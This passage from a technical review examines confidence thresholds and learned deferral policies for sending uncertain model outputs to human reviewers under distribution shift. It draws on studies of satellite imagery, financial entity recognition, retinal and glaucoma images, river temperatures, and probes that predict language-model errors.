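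In the same study, averaged over the corruptions, about 10% of all test images got a wrong label with a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would miss these errors. This is an undercount, because it includes only images whose internal representation the corruption had moved by more than the median distance. The figure was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' representations less, and Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this gave the classifier little sign that anything was wrong. However, one satellite encoder, Panopticon, also had stable representations but made the fewest confident errors of all, and the two groups of encoders differ in architecture and size as well as in their training images.

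The tests always dropped 10% of the images, so they did not measure overload. With a fixed threshold, the number of escalations would have depended on the weather.

### Scores that change places

Text offers a wider choice of confidence scores, and the best one on familiar data may not be the best after a shift. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two models that find the names of people, organisations and places. They trained the models on about 1,000 sentences from filings with the US financial regulator, then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. One model was a version of BERT that labels each word. The other was a small generative model, with half a billion parameters, that writes a structured list of the names it finds.

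For the generative model, sequence probability averages over every token of the output, while span probability averages only over the tokens in a name. Self-consistency is the share of five further sampled outputs that contain the same name. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling correct names from wrong ones, with its expected calibration error in brackets.

| Score | Filings | News | Tweets |
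|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.84 (0.51) | 0.66 (0.59) | 0.63 (0.59) |
| Span probability | 0.80 (0.36) | 0.69 (0.41) | 0.72 (0.37) |
| Self-consistency | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.12) | 0.68 (0.10) |
| BERT's highest label probability | 0.92 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.07) | 0.62 (0.07) |

BERT's score was by far the best at ranking outputs on filings and one of the worst on tweets, yet its calibration error fell slightly. Anyone who monitored only calibration would have thought the score still worked after the shift. Self-consistency was mediocre at ranking outputs on filings but did almost as well on news and tweets, and it was much better calibrated than the generative model's other scores. A developer who chose among that model's scores using only filings would have picked sequence probability, which was the worst of the three at ranking outputs on both unfamiliar datasets.

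Zheng and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall in sequence probability's performance to formatting. Most of the output consists of brackets, quotation marks and field names, which the model produces with near certainty whatever the sentence is about. These tokens, which span probability leaves out, outweigh the few that depend on the content. On tweets, the average sequence probability stayed above 0.9 even when the answer was wrong.

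Self-consistency has a different weakness, which is that it misses mistakes the model makes every time. On both news and tweets, accuracy fell in the group of names with the highest agreement. Zheng and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model kept mislabelling prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples. A threshold set at full agreement would accept these mistakes.

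### When nearly every sentence contains an error

Zheng and colleagues also tested escalating whole sentences, counting a sentence as wrong if it contained at least one error. On filings, the generative model's error rate was 34% overall and below 2% for the 40% of sentences with the highest span-based confidence. On news, it was 59% overall and about 15–25% for the small share of sentences with the highest confidence. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores could be used to pick out a usefully large group of correct ones.

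The main reason is that so few outputs were correct. With a 95% error rate, a test set of 300 tweets contains about 15 correct outputs. Even with a confidence score that ranked every correct output above every wrong one, the system could accept only those 15 and perhaps one or two wrong ones before selective risk passed 10%, so reviewers would have to see about 94% of the tweets.

The actual scores did not come close to finding those 15. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage was between 0.92 and 0.95. At this error rate, a perfect ranking would give about 0.80 and a random one 0.95. Span probability had a respectable AUROC of 0.72 on tweets, but that measures only the names the model extracted. A sentence also counts as wrong if the model misses a name, and on tweets the model found only 24% of the names. A missed name has no span and therefore no confidence score, so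 a sentence with one confidently extracted name and two missing ones can look safe. For the names the model did extract, the score still helped, and dropping the least confident 40% raised precision from 31% to 43%.

The 95% figure shouldn't be generalised, because both the generative model and its training set were tiny, and a model three times the size made errors in 86% of the tweets. Besides style, the tweets differed from the filings in topic (they were not about finance), date and annotation rules. Omissions are a more general problem, because any score computed from an output's content can miss what the output leaves out. Zheng and colleagues recommend a separate check that sends all input from a very unfamiliar source straight to people, though they did not build one.

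### A ranking that seemed to survive

Some results look more encouraging. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a model to mark the blood vessels in photographs of the retina, with the most uncertain pixels going to a person. The Dice score measures how well the marked area overlaps the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Strong noise, blur and a loss of resolution cut it from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty score fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Maganti calculates these drops as 75% and 14%, and argues that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation quality.

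The comparison makes the uncertainty score look better than it should, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, whereas a useless segmentation has a Dice score near zero. The AUROC's margin above 0.5 shrank by about 42%. The two scores also measure different things. Vessels cover only 10–15% of the pixels, so a model that marked no vessels would have a Dice score of zero but still label most pixels correctly.

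The corruptions weakened escalation more than the AUROC alone would indicate. On clean images, the error rate among accepted pixels was 45.6% lower than the overall error rate. Under mild noise and blur, it was only 7.9% lower, close to what random selection would give, although the AUROC was still 0.648. Strangely, the strong corruption did less harm, with a reduction of 25.0%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test set had only 20 images, and in a separate cross-validation the AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.83 depending on how the data were divided.

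Maganti's test on real data is better evidence that a ranking can survive a shift. The model was trained on one collection of retinal photographs and tested unchanged on two others, which were taken with different equipment and, in one case, from children. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73 on each. The AUROC went from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835, and the calibration error went from 0.043 to 0.038 and 0.035. So the model made more mistakes, but the ranking and calibration stayed about the same. This is probably because the new mistakes were of a familiar type, at the edges of vessels and in very thin ones, where the score already indicated high uncertainty. The score rarely caught bright reflections that the model mistook for vessels, because the model labelled them with high confidence.

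Temperature scaling did not help. It left the AUROC unchanged and, on the original collection, slightly increased the calibration error.

### Simulated corruption and real shifts

Simulated corruption lets researchers control the shift. They can compare the same image before and after corruption, with the right answer unchanged, and increase the severity in steps. This let Ovadia and colleagues, Lehmann and colleagues, and Rabanser and Papernot (using corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs) show that problems grow with the size of the shift. But corruption visibly damages the image, while many real shifts involve clear images of unfamiliar things.

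Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, but left some subtypes of each category out of the training data. The right answer for an unfamiliar breed of dog was still "dog". On 25 categories from ImageNet, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on unfamiliar ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

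They then corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 percentage points and unfamiliar subtypes lowered it by 9.9. If a developer tests a fixed confidence threshold on corrupted images, the fall in confidence will send many difficult cases to people. A shift towards unfamiliar subtypes that lowers accuracy equally may send fewer, in which case the developer will have overestimated the extra work for reviewers and underestimated the missed errors.

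The contrast between the two kinds of shift may be smaller for current systems. Su and colleagues trained the networks in this comparison from scratch, whereas most developers now start from a pretrained model. When Su and colleagues tried a pretrained encoder on the ImageNet categories, the two kinds of shift had similar effects on confidence. The difference in calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes also shrank, from 19.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

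On unfamiliar subtypes, confidence was less well calibrated and also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for that separation fell by 0.15–0.18 on three of the four main groups of experiments and by 0.05 on a collection of animal and plant species, where accuracy had also fallen less. For the ImageNet categories, temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar ones from 21.7 to 17.8 points. A temperature fitted on the unfamiliar subtypes removed most of the gap, but a system would have to identify the unfamiliar images to apply it. On three datasets, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12–16% of the unfamiliar ones.

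More varied training data did help. Confidence stayed much better calibrated on new subtypes when a category had many subtypes in training, and dogs, with 117, were among the best-calibrated categories. When Su and colleagues kept the number of images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four, the calibration gap fell from 31 points to 23.

Simulated conditions vary in how well they match the real ones they are meant to imitate. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label the parts of a street scene on both simulated bad weather and photographs taken in real bad weather. The correlation between the models' performance on the two was 0.76 over all conditions. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 for simulated changes in brightness against real night scenes.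 Earlier results were also mixed. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that performance on simulated blur predicts performance on real blur well, but also experiments in which performance on the usual corruptions did not predict performance on natural ones.

Agnihotri and colleagues measured output quality, not confidence scores, so their correlations don't show whether a threshold tuned on simulated fog would work in real fog. Even a high correlation wouldn't show this. It means simulation can help a developer choose between models, but the chosen model could still lose far more or far less accuracy in real fog than in simulated fog.

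Another difficulty is that the experimenter chooses how severe the simulated conditions are. Lehmann and colleagues mention EarthShift, a benchmark of satellite images with real changes in location, sensor and date, on which models became roughly 15–20% less accurate. In their own tests, the heaviest cloud cut average accuracy from 84% to 15%. A system that met only shifts like those in EarthShift would be much closer to the mild end of their tests, where confidence still predicted errors fairly well.

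## Learned deferral policies compared with uncertainty thresholds

With a confidence threshold, developers train a model to answer correctly, then set a confidence score below which its outputs go to a human. Learned deferral instead trains the system to decide when to escalate, usually using cases that a human expert also answered. The resulting policy can account for the expert's weaknesses as well as the model's. But it learns about both from one dataset, so it can become outdated if either changes.

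### Escalation as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the version that much later work builds on. They add one more label, "defer", to those a classifier can choose from. A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" then has three outputs, whose probabilities add up to 1, and the system escalates when "defer" gets the highest. Each training example needs the right label y and the expert's answer m. The loss for one example is

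−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the right label and p_defer the probability that it gives to "defer". The term −log p_y is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, which approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. The factor 1{m = y} equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, deferring earns nothing, so the network simply learns the label. When the expert was right, the network can reduce its loss by raising either probability, but the two compete for the same total.

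This is a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the number of mistakes, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. As before, η₁ and η₂ are the chances that the model and the expert are right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the network gives "defer" a probability of η₂/(1 + η₂) and the most likely label η₁/(1 + η₂). If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the expert 80%, "defer" gets 44% and the label 39%, so the system escalates. The policy therefore defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model, which is the optimal rule from the theory section when reviews cost nothing.

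Training the classifier and the deferral policy together also changes what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, with an expert who is perfect on the larger group and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone, the classifier has to fit one line to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. Trained with the option to defer, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But if a shift produces more cases than the expert can handle, the classifier must classify cases it never learned to classify.

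The proof assumes unlimited data from one fixed distribution, so its guarantee does not cover distribution shift. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* points out that even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to the loss's ideal minimum, not to how training behaves before reaching it. With several experts, policies trained on losses of this kind can underuse rare specialists and perform worse as more experts are added.

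Learned deferral also needs many expert answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids collecting most of these by using conformal prediction to find cases where the model is uncertain and a small set of past answers to choose the best expert for each. When data were scarce, this method matched or beat learned policies while using up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations.

### Seven methods on photographs of the eye

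In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether uncertainty thresholds work better on unfamiliar data than learned policies do. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and kept a tenth for testing. All seven methods they compared used the same type of image network.

Two of the methods learned to defer. The one-stage method trains a single network with an extra "defer" label. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble, then a small network that reads the ensemble's output probabilities and two measures of their spread, and either picks a label or defers. The other five apply a threshold to an uncertainty score:

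- **Softmax** uses 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the network's probability of glaucoma.
- **Ensemble** compares ten separately trained networks.
- **Bayesian neural network** learns a range of plausible values for each weight and samples ten networks.
- **SWAG** fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that a network passes through during training, and draws ten networks from it.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs one network ten times, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

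For every method except softmax, the score is the variance of the ten glaucoma probabilities.

As printed, neither learned loss uses a human expert's answers. The two-stage loss replaces 1{m = y} with a constant β, so the ideal policy defers whenever η₁(x) ≤ β, which is again Chow's rule. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to recognise its own doubtful cases. It doesn't test whether learned deferral can adapt to a particular expert, which is its main attraction.

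Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on glaucoma cases and accuracy on healthy eyes, for the images each method did not escalate. It should rise as a method escalates more images, if it escalates the right ones. On ordinary test images, the learned policies did well at first, but one started to deteriorate at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. Balanced accuracy rose as expected with softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but fell steadily with Monte Carlo dropout. Part of the reason may be that dropout affected only the layer just before the output, which limited how much the ten runs could differ.

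The two-stage policy mostly escalated glaucoma cases, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. There was some reason for this, because with no deferrals it recognised 98% of healthy eyes but only 44% of glaucoma cases. But balanced accuracy fell as it escalated more, which suggests that it was escalating the glaucoma cases it could recognise and keeping those it missed. The small network's only input is the ensemble's outputs, so the easiest sign of a glaucoma case is a high predicted probability of glaucoma, which the cases missed by the ensemble don't have.

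Both approaches made the number of escalations hard to control. A slight change in a learned policy's cost setting could produce a very different deferral rate, and every change required training a new model. With the uncertainty methods, most scores were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes sent every image to the doctor. The Bayesian network's scores differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A clinic with a fixed number of doctors would struggle to set their workload with any of these methods.

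### Blur, noise and a new camera

To simulate a shift, Wundram and Baumgartner blurred the test images or added noise, at five levels each. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, the two-stage policy's balanced accuracy fell at every deferral rate, so it was consistently escalating images it had classified correctly. The one-stage policy became erratic, and a lower deferral cost sometimes led to fewer deferrals. Of the five uncertainty methods, SWAG did best overall and Monte Carlo dropout worst, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected under noise. On this evidence, the choice of uncertainty method matters about as much as the choice between thresholds and learned deferral.

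Another test used a real distribution shift, with photographs from a camera not used for the training data. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, familiar cameras | Balanced accuracy, new camera | Glaucoma cases found, familiar cameras | Glaucoma cases found, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.51 | 49% | 4% |
| Softmax | 0.74 | 0.44 | 53% | 4% |
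| SWAG | 0.77 | 0.46 | 71% | 71% |
| Bayesian network | 0.67 | 0.54 | 39% | 17% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.77 | 0.55 | 65% | 29% |
| One-stage deferral | 0.75 | 0.55 | 64% | 58% |
| Two-stage deferral | 0.71 | 0.50 | 44% | 0% |

SWAG still found most of the glaucoma cases, but only by labelling 79% of the healthy eyes as diseased. Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that every classifier had failed and that studying deferral on these images would be meaningless. That is true of the ranking, since a useless classifier has few correct answers to keep, but the number of escalations would still be useful to know. A clinic with a new camera would need to know whether the system sent nearly every image to a doctor or kept making confident diagnoses, and the study doesn't report this. Its evidence for uncertainty thresholds therefore comes from a single dataset and from artificial blur and noise.

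### Do uncertainty methods avoid shortcuts?

Wundram and Baumgartner also claim that uncertainty methods are not prone to learning shortcuts, because the model is trained without information about how its uncertainty will be used. A threshold on the softmax score does rule out the two-stage policy's mistake of singling out likely glaucoma cases, since the score is the same for glaucoma probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

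However, the classifier can also learn a shortcut, which will affect its uncertainty score. Suppose most of the glaucoma images in a training set came from one hospital whose camera leaves a dark border. A network that relies on this border will be confident about every image that has one, including images of healthy eyes. Sampling ten versions of the network won't help if all ten rely on the border. The self-consistency score that Zheng and colleagues tested had the same weakness. The glaucoma study could not have detected such a shortcut, so the claim that uncertainty thresholds avoid shortcuts is an argument rather than a finding. It is fairer to say that a threshold avoids shortcuts in the deferral decision but not in the uncertainty score. The score can depend on a shortcut much as an error predictor for a language model can rely on the topic of the question.

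### A support gate on unfamiliar rivers

A study of river temperatures found the reverse pattern, with confidence thresholds less cautious than learned policies. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) started with a fixed model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. They trained the model on data from before 2011, and it was right on 92.7% of days from 2015 onwards. In their main scenario, which is illustrative, missing a hot day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1.

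Their rule extends the cost comparison from the theory section to errors of unequal cost. With r(x) as the estimated chance that the model is wrong about day x, h as its stated probability that the day is hot, and q as the reviewer's error rate, the system escalates when

r(x) · L > 1 + q · [100h + 3(1 − h)]

Here L is 100 if the model predicts a cool day and 3 if it predicts a hot one. Yu and colleagues prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost, provided r and h are accurate and the reviewer is equally reliable on hot and cool days. With a perfect reviewer, the system escalates a predicted cool day when the risk of error exceeds 1%, and a predicted hot day when it exceeds 33%.

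To estimate r, they fitted a small model to six groups of signals, including the main model's confidence, the disagreement within its ensemble and the distance from the training data. On the familiar river, this estimator ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it cost 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for the confidence rule, mostly because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The estimator had only about 98 errors to learn from, too few to judge reliably whether a day's risk is above or below 1%. Two learned deferral policies cost 1.048 and 1.310 units a day, more than the 1 unit it would have cost to review every day. Both were simplified versions that were trained on simulated expert answers and could not change the classifier.

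Yu and colleagues warn that the estimator can extrapolate towards low risk on a new river. They therefore added a support gate, which measures how far each day's inputs lie from the training data using Mahalanobis distance, a measure that allows for how much the inputs normally vary and how they vary together. If a day lies further out than 95% of the training days, the gate raises its estimated risk to at least one half:

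r̃(x) = r(x) if d(x) ≤ d₉₅, and max(r(x), ½) otherwise

The idea of sending unfamiliar inputs straight to people is older. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, proposed it on the grounds that people often adapt better than algorithms to new situations. What Yu and colleagues add is a statement of what it costs. Their proposition is that, with a perfect reviewer, the system escalates every out-of-support case for which an error would cost more than twice as much as a review. Whatever the model's error rate, an escalated case then costs at most

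c + q · max(cost of a miss, cost of a false alarm)

where c is the cost of a review. This is 1 unit with a perfect reviewer. With one who errs 10% of the time, the limit rises to 11.

An imperfect reviewer also changes which cases the gate escalates. If q is 10% and the model predicts a hot day, h, the model's own probability, is above one half, so the right-hand side of the escalation rule is at least 6.15. The left-hand side can never exceed 3, so the gate never escalates a day the model labels hot, however unfamiliar the river. This result depends partly on h, which may be badly wrong on a new river. The gate therefore fully overrides the model's confidence only if the reviewer is perfect.

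### Ten new stations

Yu and colleagues then applied the system unchanged to ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days. The confidence rule escalated only 8.2% to 35.6% of days and was never the cheapest option, while the learned policies escalated 68.2% to 80.7%. The learned policies' inputs included the distance from the training data, which may explain why they escalated more often. These results are evidence against any general claim that confidence is safer than learned deferral under shift.

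The gate flagged every day at every station, so the system sent everything to review at a cost of 1 unit a day. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight stations, and a learned policy had a lower cost at the other two. This result depends on reviewers never being wrong and having unlimited time. Yu and colleagues say that a system in this state needs to be calibrated on local data before anyone relies on it for long.

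Finding the days on which the model is wrong about a river is much harder than recognising that the river is unfamiliar, and the system gave reviewers with limited time little help in choosing which days to check first. Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days under review and set the reviewer's accuracy at 95%. When the system chose half of all days for review, the average cost fell by 5%, from 1.865 units to 1.773. The confidence rule did almost as well, at 1.778.

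Changing the gate's cut-off would not have helped. Yu and colleagues tried cut-offs from the most distant 1% of training days to the most distant 20%, and the gate flagged all ten stations each time. On the familiar river, moving from the 1% cut-off to the 20% cut-off raised the share of flagged days from 1.2% to 16.6%.

The gate uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect pure concept shift, such as a dam upstream starting to release colder water under the same weather and flow. It can also miss an input change that is too small or too unusual in form for its distance measure. Yu and colleagues simulated their reviewers, so the study cannot show whether a person who knew the Columbia would do well on a different river.

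### When the reviewer changes

A learned policy also depends on what it learned about the expert. Suppose a doctor who is good at spotting fractures leaves, and her replacement is better at lung disease. The images are the same and the model is as accurate as before, but the policy still sends fractures to the new doctor, who is worse at them. A plain confidence threshold would not adapt to the change either, but it was not fitted to the first doctor's strengths.

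*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a deferral policy that receives a small sample of the current expert's past answers, such as 50 images labelled before a work shift. The policy learns to use these samples by training on many experts. In a simulation with three clusters of cases, the model could only guess on one cluster. A conventional policy, fitted to the average expert, treated all experts alike, so it deferred too much to one who was right 1% of the time and too little to one who was right 95% of the time. The adaptive policy deferred no cases to the poor expert and the whole difficult cluster to the good one. On photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with simulated experts, the adaptive policy helped most when the experts' skills differed widely.

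If the sample is missing, this policy leaves nearly 99% of cases to the model. Tailor and colleagues call that a safe decision because the system has no information about the expert. It would be far from safe in a setting like the new river stations, where the model was wrong on at least a third of days.

New experts may also differ from all those in training. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* finds that earlier methods can perform poorly with such experts because they learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. If most training experts were good at melanoma, a policy might learn to defer melanoma cases regardless of what the new expert's sample shows. The proposed remedy hides the class names from the policy and gives it only the model's confidence in its top choice and the expert's apparent skill at that class. This improved results on medical images and on photographs labelled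 by real people.

### Drift within a working day

An expert's performance can change during a session, as Mou and colleagues showed with image annotators. They therefore made the deferral decision depend on time and built two versions. One has a separate "defer" output for each position in a sequence of 50 images. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and receives feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

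The tests of these policies used simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as that of three real annotators had. For an annotator who was almost perfect for the first 120 of 200 images and then declined sharply, the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to be evidence of an improvement.

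Most of this gain came from learning each annotator's timetable in advance, since withholding all feedback reduced it by at most 0.36 points. That is a weakness when an annotator departs from the timetable. A temporary 15-point drop in the annotator's accuracy shrank the smallest of the three gains from 0.9 points to 0.15. When Mou and colleagues extended the sequences by ten images and made that same annotator 10 points less accurate than at the end of the original sequence, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than a policy that ignored time. The simpler version, which reused its last "defer" output, stayed ahead of that policy throughout.

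Drift also matters only if it changes who is more reliable. In a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of radiologists' reports and scaled it to a realistic range of accuracy. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decision, so they amplified it several-fold. Their large gains on that task came from this stress test, so they don't estimate the gains a hospital would see.

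Feedback is also limited because the system learns how well the expert is doing only when it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it won't notice when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns this way while experts come and go. Its general guarantee is that total regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy in hindsight, grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) after T cases. The bound on average regret per case then shrinks as T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases. This is a worst-case limit, but it gives little assurance that the system will adapt quickly after a sudden change.

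Escalation can itself cause drift by tiring the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already sent. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines, in the paper's examples from a peak of 90–100% to a floor of 50–70%. Deferring a case can therefore lower the expert's accuracy on later ones, so the best policy may have the model handle a fairly hard case now to keep the expert fresh for a harder one later. In simulations on four image datasets, the paper's policy was more accurate than earlier learned policies at the same coverage.

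Zhang and colleagues control the workload by penalising the policy during training if it defers too many or too few cases, but nothing enforces that limit afterwards. If a shift makes the policy defer twice as often, the expert reaches the steep part of the curve in half the time, while the cases also become less familiar.

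## Measuring how much error prediction comes from the question alone

A probe that predicts a language model's errors may rely on shortcuts in the question, such as its topic or format, rather than on information about what the model knows. Seo and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone.

Seo and colleagues' probe is a small three-layer neural network that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. It runs after the model has read the question but before it has written any of the answer. Its input is the hidden state, a list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes at that point (4,096 for LLaMA-3-8B, the open model in most of their tests). They left out detectors that also read the answer, because those can succeed through reading comprehension.

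### Three shortcuts

Incomplete answer labels are one source of misleading patterns. ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, includes one about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, with "physics" as the only accepted answer. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but those answers are marked wrong. If this happens often, a probe can learn to predict an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work. Its predictions would match the labels even when the model is right, so an escalation gate that used them would send correct answers to humans. Mintaka, another question set, mostly avoids this problem because its questions include details that leave only one right answer.

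A confidence score can also predict errors from a question's topic alone. Suppose half the questions are about science, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half are about history, where it is right 40% of the time. A score that gives every science question the same high value and every history question the same low one has an AUROC of 0.77 overall, but only 0.5 within each topic. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that relies on topic would still predict that the model will get questions about Lincoln wrong.

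The third shortcut is the format of the question. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those that asked for a number.

Seo and colleagues list other possible shortcuts, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and expect that some remain undiscovered. Removing shortcuts by hand would therefore always miss some, so they tried to measure the total effect.

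### Subtracting an outside predictor's score

They call their measure the Approximate Question-side Effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask the tested model each question and record whether its answer is correct.
2. Give the same questions to a separate text encoder, which turns each one into a list of numbers. Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, which has 22.7 million parameters, compared with the tested model's 8 billion.
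3. Train a small network on the encoder's output to predict the tested model's errors. Its AUROC on new questions is the question-side effect.
4. Subtract this from the AUROC of the probe that reads the tested model's hidden state. The remainder is credited to model-side information.

In symbols, with A for AUROC, Q for question-side information and M for model-side information,

A(M) ≈ A(Q, M) − A(Q)

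The argument depends on the encoder being good enough to recognise topics and formats but too small to hold many facts. The outside predictor is trained on the tested model's record of right and wrong answers, without access to that model's hidden state. It can therefore learn that the model is weak in history, but it should not be able to tell whether the model has learned facts about Lincoln.

The outside predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across the datasets, so a good part of the performance reported for probes may not require access to the model. Seo and colleagues then tested on questions about topics absent from training. For Mintaka, they also removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions. The table gives AUROC for the 8B model, with remainders calculated before rounding.

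| Dataset and test topics | Probe | Outside predictor | Remainder | One-word-answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, familiar | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, new | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 | 0.755 |
| Explain, familiar | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 | 0.623 |

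(For Mintaka with familiar topics, the paper prints a remainder of 0.085, which does not match its own score for the outside predictor.)

On ParaRel, the probe did very well on familiar topics, but the outside predictor did almost as well. On new topics both got much worse, and the remainder doubled. Seo and colleagues conclude that the probe makes more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. That can't be literally true for ParaRel, because they changed only the test questions. Both rows use the same trained probe, which processed hidden states in the same way. The rows do show that the probe's performance fell less than the outside predictor's when the topics changed.

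The last column shows a different kind of score. Seo and colleagues instructed the model to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Without this instruction, an answer often begins with "The" or the subject of the question, and the model can give these openings a high probability whether or not it knows the answer. The instruction makes the first token a better indication of what the model has retrieved. For example, when the model was asked to explain *Breaking Dawn* in one word, its most likely first token was the beginning of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to.

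On ParaRel, one-word-answer confidence scored far below the probe on familiar topics and slightly above it on new ones. Its rise from 0.692 to 0.731 must come mainly from the different test questions, not from the topics being unfamiliar, because the method learns almost nothing from the training questions. Ordinary first-token confidence, which is just as simple, fell from 0.710 to 0.595 on the same two sets. Combining one-word-answer confidence with the probe gave the best result on new topics, 0.761.

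The results were different for long answers. The Explain dataset contains requests such as "Please give me an explanation about Simone Biles", and an answer counts as correct only if it contains no factual error. When the topics changed, the remainder shrank from 0.153 to 0.067, and from 0.160 to 0.089 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Seo and colleagues conclude that hidden-state probes generalise poorly to long answers, where success takes more than recalling one fact. One-word-answer confidence was steady on Explain but never very good, at about 0.63.

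### Problems with the subtraction

AUROC scores do not add up the way the formula requires. Because no score can exceed 1, the remainder can be at most 0.174 when the outside predictor scores 0.826, and at most 0.424 when it scores 0.576. As a share of that maximum, the probe's advantage on ParaRel fell from 35% to 30% when the topics changed.

A standard model from signal detection theory also reverses the result. Suppose that the two kinds of information are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, and that each produces bell-shaped scores with the same spread for both. Then the quantities that add up are squares:

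z(A(Q, M))² = z(A(Q))² + z(A(M))²

where z converts an AUROC into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For familiar ParaRel topics, 1.214² − 0.939² = 0.592, which implies a model-side AUROC of 0.78. For new topics, 0.534² − 0.190² = 0.249, which implies 0.69. The model-side contribution therefore rises under simple subtraction and falls under this formula. Neither set of assumptions is likely to hold exactly, so the ParaRel data don't settle whether it grew. On Explain it shrinks either way.

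The choice of encoder also affects the estimate. A question can be hard because it concerns an obscure person or needs several steps of reasoning, and a tiny encoder may represent such features badly. Any information about the question that it misses is counted in the remainder and attributed to the model. A larger encoder would miss less, but it might hold many of the same facts as the tested model, so its predictions would no longer reflect the question alone.

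A more direct test compares two predictors, one given only the question-side information and the other given the hidden state as well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports a similar comparison for detectors that also use the answer. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, divides the pairs of right and wrong answers behind an AUROC into those from the same question and those from different questions. If λ is the share from the same question, then

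AUROC = λ · AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different questions)

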